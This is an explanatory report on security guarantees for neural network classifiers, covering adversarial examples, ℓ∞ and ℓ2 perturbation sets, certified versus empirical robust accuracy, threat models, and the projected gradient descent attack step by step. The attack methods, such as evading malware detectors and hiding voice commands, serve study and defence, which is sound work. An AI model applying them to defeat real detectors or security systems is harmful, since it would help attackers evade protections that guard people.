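# Security guarantees for neural network classifiers and what a provable robustness target must specify

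## What a security guarantee for a classifier is

A security guarantee for a classifier is a statement that no attack from a stated class can make the classifier fail. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs into "truck" and "airplane", or files into "malicious" and "harmless". Many of the best classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training fits to labelled examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that even networks that are accurate on ordinary images often mislabel images that someone has deliberately altered by amounts too small to see. Carlini and Wagner observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that a malware author has defeated a detector if they can slightly edit a harmful file so that it passes as harmless but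 still does harm.

### Scores, loss and adversarial examples

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, the list has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network computes one score per category from this list, and the category with the highest score is the label. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities.

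Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. The most common is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. It is 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Ordinary training and testing use the average loss over inputs from some source. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a network with a low average loss can still do terribly on particular inputs. This matters for security because an attacker chooses the input.

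An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In much of the literature, it is a slightly altered copy of an input that the model handles correctly. The alteration can be tiny. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

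### Measuring a small change

"Slightly altered" needs a measure, and two are common. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

The size of an attack means little unless we know which distance was used to measure it. If an image has three pixels with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and an altered copy has values (0.23, 0.46, 0.90), the changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.04 and the ℓ2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. If the attacker instead changes all three pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ distance is still 0.04 but the ℓ2 distance is about 0.07. The gap between the two distances can be much larger in images with more pixels. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so changing every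 pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

An input's perturbation set contains every altered version of it that the attacker may use. In most papers, this set is a norm ball of radius ε, which contains every input within distance ε of the original.

### One quantity, two bounds

A network is robust at an input if it gives the right label to every member of the perturbation set. The network's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which it is robust. This is hard to compute. Even if the attacker could only move each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image up or down by one fixed amount, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ altered images to check, a number with more than 230 digits.

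Researchers bound a network's robust accuracy from above and below, and attacks give the upper bound. An attack that finds a misclassified image in an input's perturbation set proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. The share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried is called the empirical robust accuracy, and it can be higher than the true robust accuracy but never lower.

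The other approach is to prove. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the methods, put the task in terms of a margin: the score of the right category minus the score of a wrong one. If the smallest value that this margin takes anywhere in the perturbation set is above zero, for every wrong category, no allowed change can alter the label. A proof of that for one input is a certificate. Most methods work with a figure that is safely below the smallest margin, because the exact value costs too much to compute, and so they fail to certify some inputs at which the network is in fact robust. The share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies is the certified accuracy. It can only understate the truth. Hence

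certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same interval but confusingly calls the certified share "empirical robust accuracy". In its opening example, which uses a single MNIST network, the upper bound is 48%. One verifier certifies 22% of inputs, and two verifiers in sequence certify 36%. Because the network is unchanged, the increase comes entirely from better verification.

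Exact methods can sometimes close the gap for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran one on four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of a different size, and found either an adversarial example or a certificate for every test image. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the perturbation set after each step.

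| ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Empirical robust accuracy, PGD | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At ε = 0.1, the columns give nearly the same result. At ε = 0.4, the attack overestimates the network's robustness by almost ten points, and the older proof method underestimates it by more than thirteen.

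Outside such small cases, nobody knows the true robust accuracy, and estimates from attacks tend to fall as attacks improve. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested defences with *AutoAttack*, a fixed bundle of four attacks, and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one of 49 cases. The drop was more than 10% in 13 cases and more than 30% in 8. None of the four attacks had been adapted to the defence it faced.

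### Why surviving known attacks guarantees nothing

By 2017, researchers had proposed several defences and others had broken them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a second network on the softened outputs of a first and cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. They also reported that the gradients, which the attack uses to find which way to change each pixel, had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰. This shrinkage turned out to explain most of the defence's apparent success. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified a standard attack by rescaling the inputs to the softmax step and making two other minor changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. A month later, their new attacks succeeded on all of them. Other groups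 tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten such schemes from seven papers. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker did not know it was there but none when the attacker did, and evading it raised the average ℓ2 change needed only from 2.05 to 2.26.

In each round, the defenders tested their system against existing attacks, but a real attacker can read about the defence and design a new attack. The adversarial examples still existed, and the defence had only made them harder for one kind of search to find. Surviving any number of attacks does not rule out hidden adversarial examples, unless there is a separate argument that those attacks would have found them.

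### The proposal of 2017

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, complained that earlier defences gave no good understanding of what they guaranteed. They proposed that the defender state the guarantee first and then train the network towards it. This starts with an attack model, often called a "threat model", which is a precise statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that an attack model is needed because, without one, either no experiment can properly contradict the claim that a defence works, or any experiment can.

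For images, Mądry and colleagues describe the attacker's power by a set of allowed changes, in their experiments an ℓ∞ ball. The most harm that any of these changes can do to a single input is

$$W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

and training looks for the weights that make the average of W as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[W(\theta,x,y)].$$

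The input is x and its right label is y. The attacker adds a change δ from the set 𝒮 of allowed changes. L is the loss of the network with weights θ on the altered input x + δ, measured against the right label y. The inner problem, the "max", is the attacker's, who looks for the allowed change that gives the largest loss, W. The symbol 𝔼 averages this loss over pairs of inputs and labels drawn from 𝒟, the distribution of the data. The result, ρ(θ), is the network's expected worst-case loss, and the defender's problem, the outer "min", is to find the weights that make it as small as possible. Problems of this shape go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Two papers of 2015, one by Ruitong Huang and colleagues and one by Uri Shaham and colleagues, had already used versions of the formula for adversarial training, which is training on attacked versions of the training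 inputs. Both took the inner problem to be hard and considered only single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues added experimental evidence that an attack of many steps solves the inner problem well enough in practice.

The formula is useful because its value gives a guarantee. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy and ρ(θ) is 0.01. If some allowed change can push an input to a wrong label, the right label has at most half the probability at that point, so the worst-case loss for that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Losses are never negative, so if a share q of inputs were open to attack, the average would be at least 0.69q. That means q can be no more than 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%. As ρ(θ) goes to zero, so does the share of inputs on which any allowed attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues call a model with a nearly vanishing value "perfectly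 robust" to the attacks in the attack model, which is slightly too strong because a small value can still leave some inputs open to attack.

The inner maximum is difficult to find because the loss, as a function of δ, has many separate peaks, and reaching one does not rule out a higher one elsewhere. The loss at any change the search returns is at most the true maximum, so averaging these losses gives only a lower bound on ρ(θ). Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true and measured values the model's "obscurity" to the attack. A measured value near zero can mean that the network is robust or that its obscurity is high. Proving that ρ(θ) is small requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, which an attack does not provide.

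How much this matters in practice depends on the network and the attack. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used an exact solver to find the nearest adversarial examples for a toy network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. A leading gradient attack came within about 12% of the minimum ℓ∞ distance on average, but in many instances the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found local maxima of the loss with very similar values, but conceded that this did not rule out isolated higher ones.

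The paper is best known for two claims. The first, in the abstract, is that its methods specify "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". This describes the formula fairly if "any adversary" means any adversary restricted to the set 𝒮. The experiments established only accuracy under the attacks tried, and the paper conjectures that no other attacker using only gradients would do much better. The second claim, in the introduction, is that the findings suggest "secure neural networks are within reach". This was a forecast from empirical evidence, and the group published its networks and invited others to break them.

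### The six parts of a guarantee

The min-max formula specifies only some of what a buyer or a regulator would want to know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as the usual contents of an attack model. The six-part division below is this report's own. The example is the exact result of Tjeng and colleagues for ε = 0.1, which is one of the few results that specify all six parts.

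1. The allowed changes. In the specimen the attacker may move each pixel by up to 0.1, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. A rotation of the digit that moves pixels further than that is outside the guarantee, however natural it looks. In the formula this part is the set 𝒮.

2. The attacker's knowledge and computing power. A certificate covers every point in the perturbation set, so it makes no difference whether the attacker knows the weights or how long the search runs. The formula is equally strict. The conjecture about gradient-based attackers is weaker, because it limits the method of search.

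3. The property promised. Here it is that the right label keeps the highest score. A designer might promise less, say that the label does not change, right or wrong, or that the system either answers correctly or declines to answer.

4. The inputs covered, and the probability. The specimen covers 95.62% of the MNIST test images, each by its own certificate. An image outside the test set has no certificate until someone computes one. The formula, by contrast, averages over the whole distribution 𝒟, which nobody can observe in full.

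5. The proof. Tjeng and colleagues translated the question "is there an allowed change that produces a wrong label?" into a set of linear and whole-number constraints, and a solver showed that no solution exists. Mądry and colleagues stated a guarantee without a method of proving that a given network meets it.

6. The object that the proof is about. The constraints describe a mathematical function with particular weights. A running system also has a camera or a scanner, code that crops and rescales the picture, and hardware that rounds its arithmetic, and a proof about the function says nothing of these unless someone has put them into the constraints.

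## What the attacker may change

A guarantee covers every altered input in the perturbation set and none outside it, so it is useful only if the set includes the inputs that real attackers produce.

### Why norm balls became standard

Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture which images look alike to people. They chose the ℓ∞ ball, which other researchers were already using, and left richer notions of similarity to future work.

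Norm balls are easy to search. After each step, projected gradient descent (PGD) can return to an ℓ∞ ball by moving each out-of-range pixel to its nearest allowed value. Images in a small enough ball are also easy to label. If they all look like the original, they all have its label, and nobody needs to inspect them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that it is hard to evaluate a model automatically outside such a ball.

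The usual ℓ∞ radius for MNIST is 0.3. A change of that size leaves a digit readable but covers it in visible noise. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the usual radius is 8/255. This is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, a change that is hard to see.

The radius also has a useful upper limit, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can recover a digit from a grey square. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, a figure that only a weak attack could have produced.

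Training can fail at radii well below the ceiling. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at several radii. Its accuracy under PGD was 91% at 0.3 but 11.35% at 0.4, the score a network gets by labeling every digit a 1. This failure was specific to one training method, since one of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified had a true robust accuracy of 51% at 0.4.

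Norm balls are a poor proxy for what people notice. Moving an image one pixel to the side looks like a subtle change to a person, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change in any norm. On a handwritten digit, pixels along the edge of each stroke go from black to white, so the ℓ∞ distance is close to 1. Also, of two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original, one may look almost identical to it and the other plainly damaged.

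### A certificate in one norm says little about another

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a theorem on what happens when the defender certifies one norm and the attacker uses another. Suppose that a certificate covers every change with ℓp length up to r_p, for an input made of d numbers. The largest ℓq ball that it is sure to cover then has radius

$$r_q=\min\left(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\right)\,r_p,$$

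where 1/q counts as zero for the ℓ∞ norm. Beyond that radius there are changes that the certificate does not cover, and any of them might be an adversarial example.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. A common choice of radius for an ℓ2 certificate is 36/255. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount t, the change has ℓ∞ length t and ℓ2 length t√3072, or about 55.4t. The certified region therefore contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step of 1/255. The certificate covers an attacker who changes one value by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each, but not one who changes all 3,072 values by one step. The standard ℓ∞ attacker, with a budget of 8/255, can make changes whose ℓ2 length is twelve times the certified radius.

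Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 certificate also gives a weak guarantee. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.3 on MNIST covers some changes with an ℓ2 length of 8.4, because the attacker may change all 784 pixels by 0.3. But the largest ℓ2 ball it is sure to cover has radius 0.3, since an ℓ2 attacker can put the entire change into one pixel.

The theorem concerns only the region a certificate covers, and a network might also be robust beyond that region. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, found little sign of this on CIFAR-10. A network trained for certified robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 6.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and one trained for the ℓ2 ball had a certified accuracy of 0% in the ℓ∞ ball. Some of the uncertified inputs may still be safe.

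The 2017 MNIST network was also vulnerable to attacks outside the rules of its public challenge, which limited changes to 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit and used an attack that keeps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (the ℓ1 distance) small. They built their adversarial examples on undefended networks and tested them on the defended one, where between 39.9% and 99.8% succeeded, depending on the setting. The images they printed to show how little the attack disturbs a digit came from the 39.9% setting, so the near-total success rates involved more visible changes.

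In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger set of attacks on the same network. The table gives the accuracy that remained after all the attacks in each norm.

| Changes allowed | Undefended network | Undefended network, pixels rounded to black or white | 2017 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% |
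| ℓ2 up to 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| Up to 12 pixels, by any amount | 19% | 38% | 0% |

The 2017 network kept some of its advantage over the undefended network when changes were measured in the ℓ2 norm. But training it against one kind of change had made it more vulnerable to an attacker who could change a few pixels completely. Such an attacker could make it misclassify half of the test images by changing at most four pixels in each, compared with nine for the undefended network.

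The middle column suggests why the ℓ∞ result was so good. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past 0.5, and rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes the change. Rounding doesn't help against an attacker who can turn a white pixel black. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reported that rounding alone made an ordinary network about as robust as the 2017 network. In Schott and colleagues' figures, the ordinary network with rounding was much less robust at exactly 0.3, though the median ℓ∞ change needed to fool either network was 0.34.

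Mądry and colleagues used PGD to test their network in the ℓ2 norm and reported good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5. Schott and colleagues found that, at a radius of 1.5, a similar gradient attack left accuracy at 88%, while an attack that uses only the network's decisions cut it to 37%. Most of the apparent ℓ2 robustness was what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, meaning that adversarial examples existed but the gradient attacks failed to find them.

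### Defending against several kinds of change

A defender can define the perturbation set as the union of several norm balls. The guarantee for each input must then hold in every ball, so robust accuracy can be much lower than it is for any single ball. For example, if half the inputs fail only in the ℓ2 ball and the other half only in the ℓ∞ ball, the network has 50% robust accuracy for each ball but 0% for their union.

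Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe a simple task in which no classifier can be robust to two types of perturbation at once. Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals the label with a fixed probability of at least a half and is otherwise its opposite. There are also many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus random noise. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the sum of the weak features is informative.

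An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every feature by 2η can give the weak features of a +1 example the same distribution as those of a −1 example. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can instead reverse the strong feature. A +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack and a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack then follow the same distribution, with a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. Any classifier answers +1 equally often on both, so its error rates on the two add up to 100%. The same is true with the labels swapped. Averaged over both attacks, the error rate is therefore at least 50%, no better than always answering +1.

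Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for ℓ∞ changes paired with small rotations and shifts. They caution that real data are far more complicated than their model, so the proof does not show that the conflict is inevitable in practice. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of attack usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each alone. The worst case was MNIST with the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms together, where accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that use no gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that most earlier methods on MNIST resisted only two of three kinds of change at a time.

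Even a union of perturbation sets doesn't cover an attacker who combines changes from different sets, for instance by spending half the budget on pixel noise and half on a rotation. Tramèr and Boneh show that for linear classifiers, mixing two norms is no stronger than using the better one, but mixing noise with rotation can be stronger than either alone. They saw the same pattern in trained networks. If attackers can combine changes, the perturbation set must include those combinations.

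### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues define the perturbation set by the attacker's situation instead of by a distance. They sort attacks into five action spaces by where the attacker starts and what the altered input must still achieve.

| Action space | Starting point | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | A person cannot tell it from the original | No compelling case found |
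| Content-preserving perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | The content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view match illegally |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything | It looks or sounds genuine to a person | Giving a voice assistant a hidden command |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | It carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

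In the pay-per-view case, an attacker streams a boxing match to people who have not paid for it and has to get past a program that looks for copies of the broadcast. The attacker cannot choose a different match, and the stream must still be enjoyable to watch. But the viewers want the attacker to succeed and will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. These changes are all large in any norm, so a certificate for a small norm ball would cover almost nothing the attacker is likely to try.

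The voice assistant is harder to classify because the right perturbation set depends on how the company designed it and who is in the room. An attacker hides a command, such as an order to unlock a door, in a voicemail or a television advertisement. This counts as non-suspicious input only if somebody is listening and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. If nobody is there, the attacker can play any noise, so the input is unconstrained. Even when somebody is listening, the attacker can compose the recording from scratch, so there may be no original to measure a distance from.

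Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that used small norm balls, many of which cited security as the reason. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, instead of altering it subtly as in a favourite example. Malware authors can likewise rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, rather than making a few small edits to a random malicious file.

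They also attacked the 2017 MNIST network by changing only background pixels, leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched. Anyone could still read the digits, but the network misclassified every one. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. The background changes were so large that a norm ball containing them would also contain images of other digits, so neither enlarging the ball nor building better defences of the same kind would have helped.

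Some researchers defend norm balls, and part of the defence appears in the same paper. Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, had helped to introduce the norm-ball problem as an easily evaluated toy problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 this had not happened. The best methods trained directly on the chosen norm, and the table above shows that the result transferred poorly.

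Norm balls are also useful for testing methods, because everyone can agree on what is inside an ℓ∞ ball, whereas nobody has a formula for "the same boxing match". Goodfellow describes small-norm research in a footnote as basic research that may matter for security later. Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear rules made progress easier to measure, but object that the measurements were repeatedly wrong, since later attacks had overturned the results of 18 defences. This objection is much weaker against certificates, because a new attack inside the ball cannot overturn them.

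The best reply is that a change nobody can detect preserves the content, as Gilmer and colleagues themselves say. Any guarantee against all content-preserving changes must therefore cover every change within a sufficiently small norm ball. This makes small-norm robustness necessary for the wider guarantee, but far from sufficient. The argument assumes that the attacker can make every change in the ball. If the task rules some of them out, a detector can be secure without resisting them.

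### Sets drawn from the task

An alternative is to build the perturbation set from changes that an attacker in a particular task can make. Rotation and brightness are the simplest cases, because one number, the angle or the amount of brightening, describes the change. Both can greatly reduce accuracy. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports that brightness changes of up to 40%, chosen at random rather than by searching for the worst setting, cut a classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

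Their method extends randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. For brightness, the copies differ only in how much the method brightens or darkens them. Suppose that the random amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and that the winning label gets a share p of the votes. If brightening simply adds the same amount to every value, an attacker who brightens the image first only shifts the centre of the bell curve. No shift smaller than

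$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can cost the winner its majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9 the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.128. On a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of that size has an ℓ2 length of about 7.1, fifty times the radius of 36/255 discussed above. The certificate can reach so far because it covers a single direction of change.

Rotation is harder because rotated pixels do not line up with the original grid, so the software has to estimate the new values by averaging neighbours. As a result, rotating by 10° and then by 20° gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30°. TSS therefore samples many angles, bounds how far the picture at any angle in between can be from a sampled one, and certifies the sampled pictures with a margin large enough to cover that difference. It achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet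 for all rotations of up to 30° in either direction. This guarantee does not cover a pirate who rotates the stream and also adds a border.

A patch attacker can change every pixel in one small region anywhere in the image, like someone putting a sticker on a sign. A vote among partial views of the image can certify a label against this attack. For example, a CIFAR-10 image can be divided into 32 overlapping vertical bands, each four pixels wide, with one starting at each column and the last few wrapping around. A classifier labels each band separately, and each label counts as a vote. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight bands, so it can move at most eight votes from the winner to a rival. If "truck" leads by 25 votes to 7, the worst outcome is 17 to 15, so the patch can't change the label, whatever it contains.

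Certificates for norm balls may help a little with patches. Jiang and colleagues trained networks for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms together and found better certified robustness to patches and geometric changes, which the training did not include. They call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds. Their figure for patches on CIFAR-10 is 16%. The abstract seems to present this as the share of images certified, and the list of contributions as an increase in that share. On either reading, most images remain without a certificate.

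For text and code, the natural measure is edit distance, the number of symbols the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Spammers, for example, have long misspelt the words filters search for. Huang and others developed certificates for edit distance in 2023, and Cullen and colleagues name them as one alternative to norms.

A simple version for inserted bytes uses random deletion. The defender makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability 99%, and lets a classifier vote on what is left. If an attacker has inserted 50 bytes, a copy loses all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. Those copies are exactly what the defender would have got from the original file. So if "malicious" wins 83% of the votes on the original, it keeps at least 0.605 × 83%, or just over 50%, after any 50-byte insertion. By this argument, even a unanimous vote certifies at most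 68 inserted bytes, and a malware author can easily add thousands.

A much stronger guarantee is possible against attackers who can only add features. Suppose a malware detector looks at a list of features, such as which system functions a program calls, and the attacker cannot remove any without breaking the malware. A classifier is monotone if adding a feature never lowers its score for "malicious". A neural network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and no unit's output falls when its input rises. If a monotone detector catches a file, it also catches every version of the file with added features, however many, so the guarantee needs no radius. The proof takes one line and requires no search.

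The drawback is that no feature can count as evidence that a file is harmless, which is likely to reduce accuracy on ordinary files. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker cannot remove features. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the payload and randomize the code that decrypts it. If that hides a system call from the detector, the attacker has removed a feature while keeping the malware working, and the proof no longer applies.

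## What the attacker knows and can compute

Two attackers with the same perturbation set can have very different chances of success. One may have the network's weights and a month of computing time, while the other can only upload pictures and read the predicted labels. A certificate protects against both, but any weaker guarantee depends on what the attacker knows, how much they can compute, and whether they act before or after the defender.

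### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. Gilmer and colleagues also assume this attacker has the training data. A query-only attacker, often called a "black-box" attacker, knows none of this but can submit inputs, sometimes only a limited number, and see how the system labels them. A third kind of attacker, between these two, knows roughly how the defender built the network and what data it learned from. This attacker can mount a transfer attack by training a similar network, building adversarial examples against it and sending them to the real one.

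Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through employees, stolen devices and reverse engineering, and the defender may never learn of the leak. A key, by contrast, is short and easy to replace.

Keeping a network's weights secret is a poor way to secure it. Every copy of a product that runs on the customer's device contains the weights. Replacing them means retraining, and many of the old adversarial examples would still work on the new network. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network using a second network trained the same way from a different random start. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 64.2%. It fell to 45.8% when they used the real weights, so secrecy prevented less than half of the loss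 in accuracy.

### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. An attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model always produces the same kind of input, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them, as the operator of a spam filter does after a spam campaign begins.

If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and design an attack for it, so the defender has no fixed kind of input to learn. For example, the ten detection schemes that Carlini and Wagner defeated could recognize the output of existing attacks, but not of attacks built to evade them. In the min-max formula of 2017, the defender moves first. The attacker's maximum is inside the minimum over the weights, so the attacker responds to whatever weights the defender has chosen.

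With most products, the defender moves first by releasing the product. The game may then repeat, and the defender can respond to each new attack with an update. This helps with spam, where one message that gets through does little harm, but much less with a door lock that uses face recognition. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* describes a competition with repeated moves, in which attackers could query individual models and adapt to them, and defenders could improve their models in response. The paper compares this to cryptography, where the real test of a system is also an attack designed for it.

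The order of play also matters when a defence makes random choices, for example by adding noise to each input before classifying it. Let A(δ, r) be 1 if the change δ fools the system when its random draw is r, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_r\,[A(\delta,r)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} A(\delta,r)\right].$$

When a classifier makes random choices, an attacker's success can depend on whether they know the outcome before choosing how to change the image. Suppose a system picks one of two networks at random for each image, and one allowed change fools only the first network while another fools only the second. An attacker who can predict the draw succeeds every time, while one who can't succeeds half the time. With ten attempts and a new draw for each, even the second attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.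 A guarantee for a randomized system must therefore specify whether the draws stay secret and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### No adversarial example, or none that anyone can find

A weaker guarantee than a certificate would allow adversarial examples to exist but ensure that no attacker with a stated amount of computing power can find one, except with tiny probability.

Encryption relies on the key being hard to find. The right key always exists, and an attacker who guessed it could read the message. But a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so nobody expects to guess it. A classifier with adversarial examples could be secure in the same sense if finding them were equally hard.

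The weaker guarantee, that nobody can find an adversarial example within the attacker's budget, is easier for a network to meet but harder to prove. A certificate is a proof about one mathematical function, whereas proving this guarantee means ruling out every search method that fits the budget, including methods nobody has invented yet.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues proposed a limit of this kind. Their attacker, which they called a first-order adversary, uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel becomes brighter.

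Their standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and check whether the label has changed.

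In symbols, one round is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big),$$

where sgn keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient and Π is the return to the perturbation set. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 with a radius of 0.3. A pixel that starts at 0.20 may then take any value from 0 to 0.50. If it has reached 0.495 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.505 and the return brings it back to 0.50. Using only the sign makes sense for an ℓ∞ ball, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one pixel leaves no less room for the others.

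In adversarial training, the defender runs this attack on each training image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. The gradient of the loss at the attacked image then shows how to change the weights to reduce the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because these networks contain functions with sharp corners and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

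Robustness depends heavily on the attack used in training, and also on the size of the network. Networks trained against a single large gradient step resisted that step but had no robustness to PGD at the usual radii. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although networks of that size could be trained to classify unaltered images.

### The evidence of 2017

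Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with 100,000 random restarts on each of five images from each dataset. The final losses for each image clustered without outliers, but the local maxima were typically as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the loss was lower between them.

This is good evidence that more random restarts would have changed little for those images. If 100,000 independent starts never lead to an unusually high peak, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points do. But an attacker who needs only one adversarial example can choose starting points more cleverly than at random. The histograms also covered only ten of the 20,000 images in the two test sets.

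Attacks from different starting points can reach similar losses but produce different labels, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the label of an image near the boundary between two categories. On MNIST, a 100-step attack reduced accuracy to 91.8% from one starting point and to 89.3% from twenty.

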